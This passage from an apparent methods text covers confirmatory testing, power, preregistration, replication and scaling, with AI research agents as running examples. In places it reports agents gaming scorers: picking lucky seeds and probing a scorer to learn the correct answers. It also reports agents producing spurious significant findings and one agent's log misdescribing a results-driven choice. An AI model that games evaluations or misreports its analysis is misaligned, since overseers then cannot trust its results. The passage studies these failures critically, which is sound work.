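Researchers can disagree about what a measurement means even when the record is complete and the numbers are accurate. In 2023 the developers of A-Lab, the robotic laboratory discussed earlier, reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. To identify each product, A-Lab shone X-rays through a powder and compared the pattern of peaks with the one expected from the target material.

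A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the patterns and argued in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought its automated analysis of the patterns was unreliable. They also objected that the predicted materials had each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in many real materials different elements share the same positions at random. They concluded that about two thirds of A-Lab's successes were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

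Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The later reanalysis supported most of the materials, and the correction narrowed the meaning of "novel".

The X-ray patterns are evidence that A-Lab made the target, but showing that the target is new to science also requires a search of the materials chemists already know. The five checks on the record would not have revealed this problem, because the patterns were real and A-Lab had measured them as described. Because the patterns were available, the critics could challenge the interpretation without making any of the materials again.

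## Confirming a result on fresh data

A result can be perfectly documented and still be the luckiest of 200 attempts. To pass the next gate, a change must raise the score again on new training runs and on questions the agent has never used. Nobody can adjust this test once it has started.

Suppose one of the 13 changes that passed the agent's search over 200 showed a gain of 2.2 points on two seeds. Before testing it again, the team writes a plan:

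| Part of the plan | Entry for this change |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new recipe scores higher than the old one on this model. |
| Measure | The share of reserved questions answered correctly at the end of training |
| Runs | 27 of each recipe, on seeds listed in the plan |
| Exclusions | None. A run that collapses keeps its score, and a run that a hardware fault stops starts again on the same seed. |
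| Analysis | The difference between the two average scores |
| Pass mark | 0.45 points |

The team then does the 54 runs, scores them once and publishes the outcome, even if the change fails.

Experiments on AI models that another company hosts need a longer plan, because the company may change the model without renaming it. Vaccaro proposes a template in which researchers record the exact version of each model, the date they used it, the full text of every prompt, the limit on retries and how they handle refusals and garbled answers. If a language model grades the answers, the plan also includes its version and instructions. Researchers also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot, because a wording chosen from 15 may be the one that happened to give the expected result, even if the researcher did nothing wrong.

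Readers also need to know that the plan is older than the data. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of a language model, froze its plan on 26 October 2026 and computed a hash of the plan and of every script. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The study's analysis program stops if a script no longer matches its hash. Only the researchers' private repository records the time of the freeze, so outsiders can check that a copy of the plan is unaltered but not that it predates the data. Registering the plan with an outside service would solve this.

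### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that successful predictions matter because they are evidence against overfitting, or matching the accidents of one dataset along with its real pattern. They compared two scientists, one who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and another who builds a theory on all of it. Even if both theories fit all the data, the second scientist may have achieved the fit by adding complications, which the first could not have done for data still unseen.

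On this account, fresh data help because readers seldom know enough about how a result came about to judge it without them. The date of a prediction doesn't matter in itself. If readers knew exactly how someone had traded simplicity against fit, they could judge the theory without a prediction. Similarly, a reader who knows that an agent tried 200 changes can discount the winning change's score.

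According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test only if it would probably have failed the test had it been false. The agent's search was not a severe test of the claim that it had found an improvement, because if all 200 changes had been useless, the chance that at least one would pass was more than 99.99%. In the confirmatory test, by contrast, a useless change has a 95% chance of failing.

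### How many runs the test needs

The number of runs should depend on the smallest gain worth having, which the team has to choose. If s is the standard deviation of a single run's score and d is the smallest gain worth having, a one-sided 5% test with 90% power needs this many runs of each recipe:

n = 2 × (1.64 + 1.28)² × s² / d²

As before, 1.64 sets the error rate and 1.28 sets the power. With s at 1 point and d at 0.8 points, n is 27.

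The pilot's 2.2 points is a poor choice for d because the winner's curse inflated it. Using it gives only 4 runs of each recipe, and a test that small has only 30% power if the true gain is 0.8 points. Kraemer and colleagues warned psychiatrists in 2006 that estimates from small pilots are so imprecise that planning with them leads some researchers to abandon good ideas and others to run trials that are too small. They advised planning around the smallest effect that would matter to patients.

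A test can also rule out a gain of 0.8 points, if the measured gain is so low that a real improvement of that size would do as badly only 5% of the time. Anything between this mark and the pass mark is inconclusive:

| | 4 runs of each recipe | 27 runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The change passes if it gains at least | 1.16 points | 0.45 points |
| The test rules out 0.8 points if the change gains less than | −0.36 points | 0.35 points |
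| Chance of an inconclusive result, if the true gain is 0.8 points | 65% | 5% |
| Chance of an inconclusive result, if the change is useless | 65% | 5% |
| Average measured gain when a true gain of 0.8 points passes | 1.6 points | 0.85 points |

The small test uses fewer resources, but it is inconclusive about two thirds of the time. When a real improvement passes the small test, its measured size is twice its true size.

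Passing the larger test shows that the change helps, but the gain may not be 0.8 points. If the measured gain is 0.7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.2. A team that will adopt the change only if it adds more than 0.4 points needs a higher pass mark. The test then has to distinguish a gain of 0.8 points from 0.4 instead of from zero, and halving that difference quadruples the number of runs, to 108 of each recipe.

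The pilot does provide a good estimate of s. For each of the 200 changes, the agent trained the model twice with the change and twice without it. These 800 runs form 400 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differ only in their seeds. Together the pairs measure the noise to within a few percent, though each pair gives little information about the gain from one change. The estimate matters because the test would need 61 runs of each recipe if s were 1.5 points instead of 1.

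### What published improvements would need

Zeng, Lan and colleagues did this calculation in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) for methods that improve an AI agent by rewriting its prompts, skills, memories or supporting software without changing the underlying model. Across 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the papers gave a measure of the variation, and only 6 of the results averaged more than one run of the method.

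To find out how much such results vary, they ran seven methods repeatedly on up to six models, for a total of 1,030 runs and more than 2 million test attempts. The table gives the number of independent runs each method would need for 80% power:

| Benchmark | Margin of 1.2 points | Margin of 3.4 points | Margin of 3.4 points, scoring each product many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 1 |
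| OfficeQA (questions about government documents) | 75 | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 3 |

The last column is lower because the variation has two sources. A method produces a different prompt or skill on each run, and the same prompt scores differently on each test. Scoring each prompt or skill repeatedly removes only the testing noise, which is most of the variation on Terminal-Bench but a smaller share on ALFWorld. A team should therefore measure both sources before choosing between more runs and more scoring.

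If four methods were each run once on Terminal-Bench, the best one would score highest 33% of the time, while a random guess would identify it 25% of the time.

More runs cannot fix a bad measure. In an audit by Zeng and colleagues, some methods had gains of 10 to 40 points, easily large enough to detect, but the researchers traced most of these gains to quirks in the scoring. The SpreadsheetBench grader, for example, treated every formula as an empty cell. Telling an unimproved agent to write numbers instead of formulas raised one model's score by 29 points, almost as much as the 31 points from the full method. After the researchers repaired the graders, the median gain in the audit fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. These methods would have passed a confirmatory test with the old graders every time, so someone should check how a change raises the score before freezing the measure.

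Their study does not cover changes to a model's training, so the run counts do not apply directly to a new training recipe.

### Testing several candidates

If the agent's lenient screen sends 46 changes to confirmatory tests, about 36 of them are useless. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, the chance that at least one passes is 84%. This may be acceptable if the team can tolerate one or two bad changes among the ten or so it adopts.

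If a single false acceptance would do serious harm, the team can divide the 5% by 46, as geneticists divide it by a million, and test each change at about 0.1%. With this Bonferroni correction, each test needs 60 runs of each recipe. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of accepted changes that are useless. The team ranks the changes from lowest to highest p-value and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is below 5% × k/46. If k is nine, the cutoff is about 1%.

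All the candidates can share one set of runs of the old recipe. With about 110 runs in that set, 16 runs of each candidate measure the gains as precisely as 27 runs of each candidate against 27 separate runs of the old recipe. This takes about 850 runs in total instead of 2,480. The large shared set also reduces the chance that an unlucky baseline skews every comparison.

The winner's curse returns if the team then highlights the best result. If nine changes pass and each truly adds 0.8 points, the highest measured gain will be about 1.2 points, so the team needs another test to quote a figure for that change alone.

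### Stopping early

A team that wants to check the results as they come in needs a test designed for repeated checking, which often finishes sooner than an ordinary one.

One such test works like a bet. The team starts with a stake of 1 and trains the old and new recipes in pairs. After each pair, it multiplies the stake by the probability of the measured difference if the true gain is 0.8 points, divided by the probability of that difference if the change does nothing. If the new recipe wins by x points, the multiplier is e^(0.4x − 0.16). A 2-point win multiplies the stake by 1.9, a tie by 0.85, and a 1-point loss by 0.57. The change passes if the stake reaches 20.

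If the change does nothing, these bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 coin and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. This limit holds however often the team checks the results. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts it with the p-value, which requires a sample size fixed in advance.

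If the true gain is 0.8 points, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 pairs on average, compared with 27 in the fixed test. But to keep 90% power, the team has to plan for about 40 pairs, and a change that brings no improvement will usually use all of them. The team can drop an unpromising candidate at any time without raising the false-positive rate, but it will sometimes drop a real improvement.

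*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a simpler bet to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The agent answers the same questions with the old and new prompts, and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Each question that only the new prompt gets right multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each that only the old prompt gets right halves it. Eight straight wins for the new prompt are enough to reach 20, but after two losses it needs 11 wins. The stake tends to grow only if the new prompt wins more than 63% of the disagreements, so the test can miss a small improvement.

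In trials on small Qwen models, ZayxShawn hid one large improvement among many poor edits. A simple rule of accepting any edit that scored higher let in 3 or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When the improvement was smaller, about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points, while the simple rule gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits. The 5% limit on the chance of accepting a useless edit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that tries 100 useless edits may still accept about five.

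### Correcting for the search without new data

Sometimes nobody can collect fresh data. An agent that analyses 30 years of survey answers cannot go back and ask different people. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) proposes a correction that relies on an agent's ability to repeat its whole search from the beginning with no memory of the first attempt, which human researchers cannot do.

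They first measured the problem by giving agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asking for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99 datasets.

The correction estimates how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. Draw many random subsets of the data, and run the agent's chosen analysis on each.
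2. Sort the subsets into those with a p-value at least as low as the one the agent reported, and the rest.
3. Give each subset to a fresh copy of the agent, with the original instructions, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.

If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, its choice did not depend on the result, and the p-value can stand. Otherwise, with p for the reported p-value, a for the share of copies that choose the analysis when it looks favourable, and b for the share that choose it when it does not:

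corrected p-value = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In one example, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which had a p-value of 0.0123. Its log described the comparison as a check on breadth, not a decision driven by results. But its copies chose the same analysis 79 out of 500 times when that analysis looked favourable and 32 out of 500 times when it did not. The corrected p-value is 0.030, so the result is weaker but still significant.

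On the simulated data with no effects, the correction cut the share of significant results from 98% to 5.1%. But when the researchers added an effect that a preplanned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it 50% of the time. For a larger effect, the rates were 99% for the preplanned test and 88% for the corrected one. A confirmatory test is therefore usually the better choice when it is practical to collect new data.

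The method also needs hundreds of repeated searches, and it fails if the copies almost never choose the original analysis. In 19 of the 99 datasets without effects, none of the 640 copies chose it. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that no person changed the instructions after seeing a result and that the agent describes its analysis accurately, though many agents do not.

### Objections to fixing the plan in advance

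Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration does little to improve a theory. A researcher can preregister a guess with no good reason behind it, and the guess is no better explained if it comes true. Defenders of preregistration can accept this, because a plan still protects the error rate of a test. A team choosing a training recipe may only need to know whether the score goes up, but it would need separate evidence to claim why.

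In a 2021 paper on formal methodology, Devezer and colleagues disputed the rule that researchers must never use the same data twice, showing that a second use can be valid if the analysis accounts for the first. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues does this, but it requires repeating the search several hundred times. A blog post called *the torture of straw men* objects that the claims Devezer and colleagues attacked are only similar to those that reformers defend. Few reformers would say that reusing data is always wrong. In practice, the reason to use fresh data is that the right adjustment is often unknown, particularly when an agent has made hundreds of choices.

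Rubin and Donkin argued in 2022 that an exploratory test can be more convincing than a confirmatory one. A researcher who has seen the data may notice that the planned analysis is unsuitable, and readers can judge the reasons for a better one no matter when the researcher thought of it. This is a strong argument against keeping to a bad plan. If some of the reserved questions have wrong reference answers, for example, the team should correct them and report the scores from before and after the correction. But readers can judge the reasons for an analysis only if they know what else the researcher tried. An agent can write a good reason for almost any choice, so its reasons are weak evidence that the result did not influence the choice.

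### Whether fixing the plan helps

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Honest testing is very unlikely to produce 96% positive results. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need 96% power, and typical studies have far less. Selective publication or flexible analysis must have removed many negative results. The 44% rate is believable. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it would mean that a little under half of the hypotheses were true.

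The comparison was not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the format. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, which would lower the share of positive results. A lower share also does not prove that the positive results are more reliable, although Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias or fewer false positives is a plausible explanation for the gap.

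A more direct test would follow new ideas from pilot to replication. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) appeared to do this. Four laboratories ran preregistered confirmatory tests with large samples on 16 new findings from pilots, then repeated each other's work. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and that effects were 97% as large when a different laboratory repeated them. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* presented the study as proof that low replicability is not inevitable. The organisation's director, Brian Nosek, helped lead the study.

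*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), says the authors misstated what the project was designed to test and wrongly said that the analyses behind their main claim were preregistered. It also says they chose measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and reported the data incompletely.

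Bak-Coleman and Devezer had raised these problems in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. The project's original aim was to test a "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon could make the effect shrink. The laboratories found no support for this, and the project's paper left most of that result to its supplement and reported on replicability instead. Preregistration is meant to prevent this kind of switch. It did not do so here, but the registered plan let the critics prove that the switch had happened.

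The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so it could not show that the careful methods caused the high success rate. Jessica (2024), who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, found in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that it used "original discoveries" inconsistently, sometimes for the pilot results and sometimes for the results of the confirmatory tests.

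The answer can change greatly depending on which results count as "original". In the agent's search with the strict screen, 13 changes pass the pilot and about 4 pass the confirmatory test. If "original" means the pilot results, 31% hold up in the next test, but if it means the confirmed results, about 80% hold up when another team repeats them with 90% power. A success rate for a staged process therefore means little unless the report also gives the stage where counting began and how many ideas had dropped out by then.

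The retraction does not show that large samples and fixed plans fail. In a comment on Jessica's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that preregistration can improve good science but cannot make bad science good.

### Having someone else repeat the test

In the agent's strict scheme, a change that passes the confirmatory test has an 89% chance of being real, or odds of about 8 to 1. If a second team repeats the test with 27 runs of each recipe and the change passes again, the odds rise to about 144 to 1. If the change fails, the odds fall only to a little under even, because one real improvement in ten fails such a test. The team would then need more data before it could call the first result false.

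This calculation assumes that the two tests can't go wrong for the same reason. They could if both teams used the same faulty code, so the second team should work from the written description of the change, write its own code, draw its own seeds and use different questions. It should look at the original code only afterwards, to explain any disagreement.

AI agents make such repetitions easier to run but also less independent. Two copies of the same model may misread the description in the same way, so the second agent should be a different model, or a person should write the parts most likely to go wrong. The second agent's score or budget also should not depend on whether it confirms the finding, because an agent rewarded for each confirmation has the same incentive as the agent that proposed the finding.

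Few real repetitions are fully independent. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents with opposing views on immigration reached opposing conclusions. They used the original prompts and the published replication package, after correcting the data, and they were proposing a rival to the m-value. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 they got much the same result. Of the 18 agents told to oppose immigration, 13 found that it had a significant negative effect on support for welfare, compared with 12 of 17 in the original. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent with a pro- or anti-immigration view reported a significant result that supported its view.

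## Testing at full scale and under other conditions

Once a second team has repeated the confirmatory test, there is good evidence that the new recipe helps one small model, trained on one dataset and scored on one kind of task. But the people who might adopt it probably want to train a much larger model, on other data, next year. The recipe could fail them even if both tests were correct:

| Why a confirmed gain can disappear | What might happen to the recipe |
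|---|---|
| The effect depends on scale. | It helps a small model learn rare words, which a large model learns anyway. |
| The baseline improves. | Someone tunes the old recipe properly, and it catches up. |
| The sample was unusual. | The training data contained many duplicates, and the recipe helps only with those. |
| The method fits one setting. | An agent adjusted the recipe over hundreds of runs to suit this model and this benchmark. |

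### Nudges in trials and in government

A gain can also seem to disappear at scale because it was never as large as reported. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos studied this for nudges, which are small changes to the way an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. They obtained every trial run by two large American "nudge units", which test such changes for governments, and compared them with nudge trials published in academic journals. The nudge units' 126 trials covered 23 million people.

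Nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisation wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals' trials, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the difference came from journals favouring positive results, a bias made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges themselves, such as their topic and how they tried to influence people.

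If journals had published every trial, the academic average would have been nearer 3.6 points, and the drop to 1.4 would have been much smaller. The study compares two collections of nudges and doesn't follow the same nudge from a small trial to a national programme, so it can't show how much any one nudge's effect weakened at larger scale.

Some programmes become less effective when they are expanded. The economist John List calls this a "voltage drop" and gives five reasons. The early result may have been a false positive. The first participants may have been unusually keen. The programme may depend on something scarce, such as excellent teachers. It may have side effects that appear only when many people take part. For example, coaching helps one job-seeker beat the others to a vacancy, but coaching all of them doesn't create more vacancies. Finally, costs may grow faster than benefits.

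California ran short of experienced teachers after 1996, when it paid schools to cut class sizes across the state. Schools hired many beginners, which offset part of the benefit. List advises building such limits into the first trial, for example by using the kind of teachers a large programme could hire. A team testing a training recipe can do the same by giving it only as much tuning as a large model would get.

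### Choosing conditions that could break the claim

A team can't test every condition, so it should start with those most likely to make the claim fail. To find them, it can list what stayed the same in all the earlier runs, such as model size, data and training length, and ask which of these the gain might depend on. For example, if the recipe seems to work by taking smaller steps early in training, a much longer run is a good test because the early steps may matter less there. Someone who doubts the claim should choose at least one of the conditions.

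It helps to change one thing at a time and then run one test with everything changed, as it will be in real use. If only the combined test fails, the team at least knows that no single change caused the failure by itself. The old recipe should get as much tuning as the new one in every condition.

The team also needs to set a rule for mixed results beforehand. Requiring the recipe to pass in every condition is too strict. If it helps in all ten conditions and each test has 90% power, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. A better rule might require a clear average gain and no clear loss in any condition.

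More runs in one condition can't replace testing in more conditions. Suppose the recipe's true gain averages 0.8 points across datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The recipe would then do harm on about 9% of datasets. A thousand runs on a single dataset could not reveal this, but the same thousand spread over 20 datasets probably would.

### Testing a trend over several sizes

Model size needs special treatment because the team often doesn't have enough computing power for a proper test at the size it cares about. A model ten times larger usually trains on about ten times as much data, so each run takes about 100 times as much computation.

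Suppose the small model has 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the team wants to use the recipe on a model with 10 billion. It runs the confirmatory test at three smaller sizes, with 27 runs of each recipe at every size:

| Parameters | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.8 points |
| 100 million | 0.6 points |
| 1 billion | 0.4 points |
| 10 billion (forecast) | 0.2 points |

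The forecast extends a straight line through the measured gains, and it is less certain than the measurements. Each measured gain has a standard error of 0.27 points. The forecast has a standard error of 0.27 × √(1/3 + 2²/2), or about 0.41 points. The 1/3 comes from averaging three sizes, and the 2²/2 comes from extending the line two steps beyond the middle size. The forecast's 95% interval is therefore −0.6 to 1.0 points.

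The gain may not be shrinking at all. The slope is −0.2 points per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 0.19, so a constant gain of 0.6 points fits the measurements almost as well. To detect a slope this small with 90% power, the team would need about 213 runs of each recipe at every size. Researchers often compare models by loss instead of benchmark scores, partly because loss tends to vary less between seeds.

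The true trend may also bend. A good check is to forecast the result at the largest size the team can run, using only results from smaller sizes, and to record the forecast before that run. If the forecast is wrong, the team has little reason to trust the same line at 10 billion.

### Optimizers that lost most of their lead

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested published alternatives to AdamW, the usual optimizer, at several model sizes. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. The papers proposing these alternatives had claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Here a speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as much training data to reach the same loss.

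The study compared ten alternative optimizers with AdamW on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, it tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss by more than a small margin. For the largest model, it predicted the best settings from those found on the smaller models.

Much of the claimed advantage came from a weak baseline. Many of the papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Tuning only the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast at the smallest model size.

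Even this smaller advantage shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speed-up was only about 1.1 times, and it no longer led to better benchmark scores. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks, and Muon, one of the fastest alternatives, averaged 66.98%. A trend fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, about six times the size of the largest model in the study.

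The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. Muon led when models trained on a standard amount for their size, but two other optimizers overtook it with eight times as much. Some optimizers were ahead midway through training and behind at the end, so a pilot that stops early may choose the wrong one. Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizers differently in the same year. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because Semenov's group used much smaller batches in its most thoroughly tuned experiments, so the model processed less text at each step.

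### Predicting large runs from small ones

Some of Muon's decline may have come from its settings. Researchers can't tune a large model by trial and error, so they tune a small one and use a rule to adjust the settings for larger sizes. If the rule suits the old method better than the new one, the new method's advantage will appear to shrink as models get larger.

Wen and colleagues checked their rule by running a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss they found, but they report this check only for AdamW.

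Other work suggests that Muon is harder to predict. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that the best settings for a small model were not the best for a wider one when both used Muon. A forecast based on the small model's settings therefore diverged from what Muon could achieve with the best settings for the wider model.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and similar optimizers can keep their gains across model sizes if researchers adjust the settings properly. Two published rules for setting Muon's learning rate failed in its tests, but a third worked. One of the failed rules came from a group that had also changed the batch size, training length and number of layers as its models grew, which may explain why the rule had worked for them.

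*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also found an advantage for Muon in diffusion models, which generate images and similar data. Muon learned more per step than AdamW at all four sizes tested, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Its loss was lower, and its best score for output quality was 13% to 19% better. But each step took longer, which cancelled some or all of the advantage when both optimizers had the same amount of time, so it is doubtful that Muon saves time.

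The evidence leaves open whether Muon's advantage must shrink in large language models, but it shows that a team comparing recipes at scale has to retune both and measure the saving in the resource it will actually spend.

### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested how far the discoveries of AI agents carry over to other conditions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

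The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy here is the student's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If that were 80% and the teacher's accuracy were 60%, a student with 70% accuracy would score 0.5.

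Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

However, the 0.97 came from a search. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test questions became part of that search. Some agents picked random seeds that scored well by chance. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answers were correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it found, but the 0.97 is still an exploratory result because the agents used the scores to guide so many attempts.

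In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, checking mathematics answers and checking computer code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half as high. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on what the student already knew, and the student knew much less about code.

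Finally, they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. If the report is right, the method that scored 0.97 has not been tested on the production system.

The method corrects the teacher's labels by using the strong model's preference between two replies. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to help much. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for the preferences was too simple. Their test can't show whether they are right, because it changed the model, the data and the training system at once. Running the method on the production data with the small models, and on the original data with Sonnet 4, would have helped to locate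 the problem.

### Withheld benchmarks and larger models

One lesson Anthropic drew was that agents should search on several datasets at once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks together, and the researchers withheld another benchmark from them.

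The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. These are the highest scores from up to 221 attempts, so they are probably too high. On the withheld benchmarks, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. When agents searched on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues then applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, with up to 14 billion parameters, and the gains remained. In several cases the larger model also came from a different developer, which makes the test harder. But they had chosen which methods to try by their scores on the withheld benchmark, and they tested the larger models on the same benchmark. They treat Petri, a tool in which an AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, as the fresh test because they had not used it to select anything.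 Models trained with these methods did better than untrained ones on almost all of the Petri audits, at both sizes.

The checks for harmful side effects were weaker. Anthropic announced that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but in the report's appendix, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, and the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if nothing had changed and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The results aren't fully independent, since they share test questions and some models, but the pattern deserves a larger test.

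The production experiment in August tested something different from the one in April. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 start a new search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training, rather than transfer any of the small-model methods. After more than 50 attempts in 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent had been optimizing for that same audit, so the 65% is also a search score.

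| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agents searched | One chat dataset, with one pair of small models | Three to five benchmarks for each of ten behaviours, on small models |
| New tasks | The best method worked on mathematics and, less well, on code. The second failed on code. | The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. |
| Larger models | No separate test | Gains remained on models up to 4.7 times as large. |
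| Production model | One method transferred, with no significant gain | A new search came close to the released model on the audit it optimized. |
| What the researchers concluded | Agents can do research that a score can judge, but their methods may not work elsewhere. | Agents may soon be practical for reducing well-understood bad behaviour. |

Both conclusions are about what agents can do, and the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence for any particular method. Anthropic calls the August results "early positive signals" and notes that nobody tested whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. That would be an obvious next test, because a production model goes through a lot of such training.

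### Findings that need an expiry date

Even a claim that holds for every current model may not hold for the next generation. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. Recent leading models rarely invent references.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend in the effect by model release date, and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with the published size. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. For the fake references, that would mean a rate of 11% or less.

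| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, inventing the names of software packages, falling for hidden instructions |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | AI judges favouring their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

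Most of the expired findings were about things models couldn't do, which developers have a reason to fix. One finding reversed. Early models preferred abstracts written by AI, but the trend is now in the opposite direction. An expired effect can still be strong in some models, because expiry depends on the trend across all of them. The winner's curse in the original papers may also explain part of the drop, but it would not explain a difference between older and newer models on the same test.

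Publication is slow compared with these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its result may be sound for that model, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of newer ones.

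*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that one new release can overturn a ranking of models, while a finding about how far students trust AI may stay useful for much longer. It recommends that researchers date each claim, record any changes to the tested system until the paper is accepted, and repeat sensitive tests on a newer model where justified. Researchers should add updates to the record without replacing the earlier results.

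The claim about the training recipe should come up for review when the standard recipe changes, when the team moves to a new kind of model, or after a year if neither has happened. If nobody has repeated the test by then, the label should cover only the models already tested.

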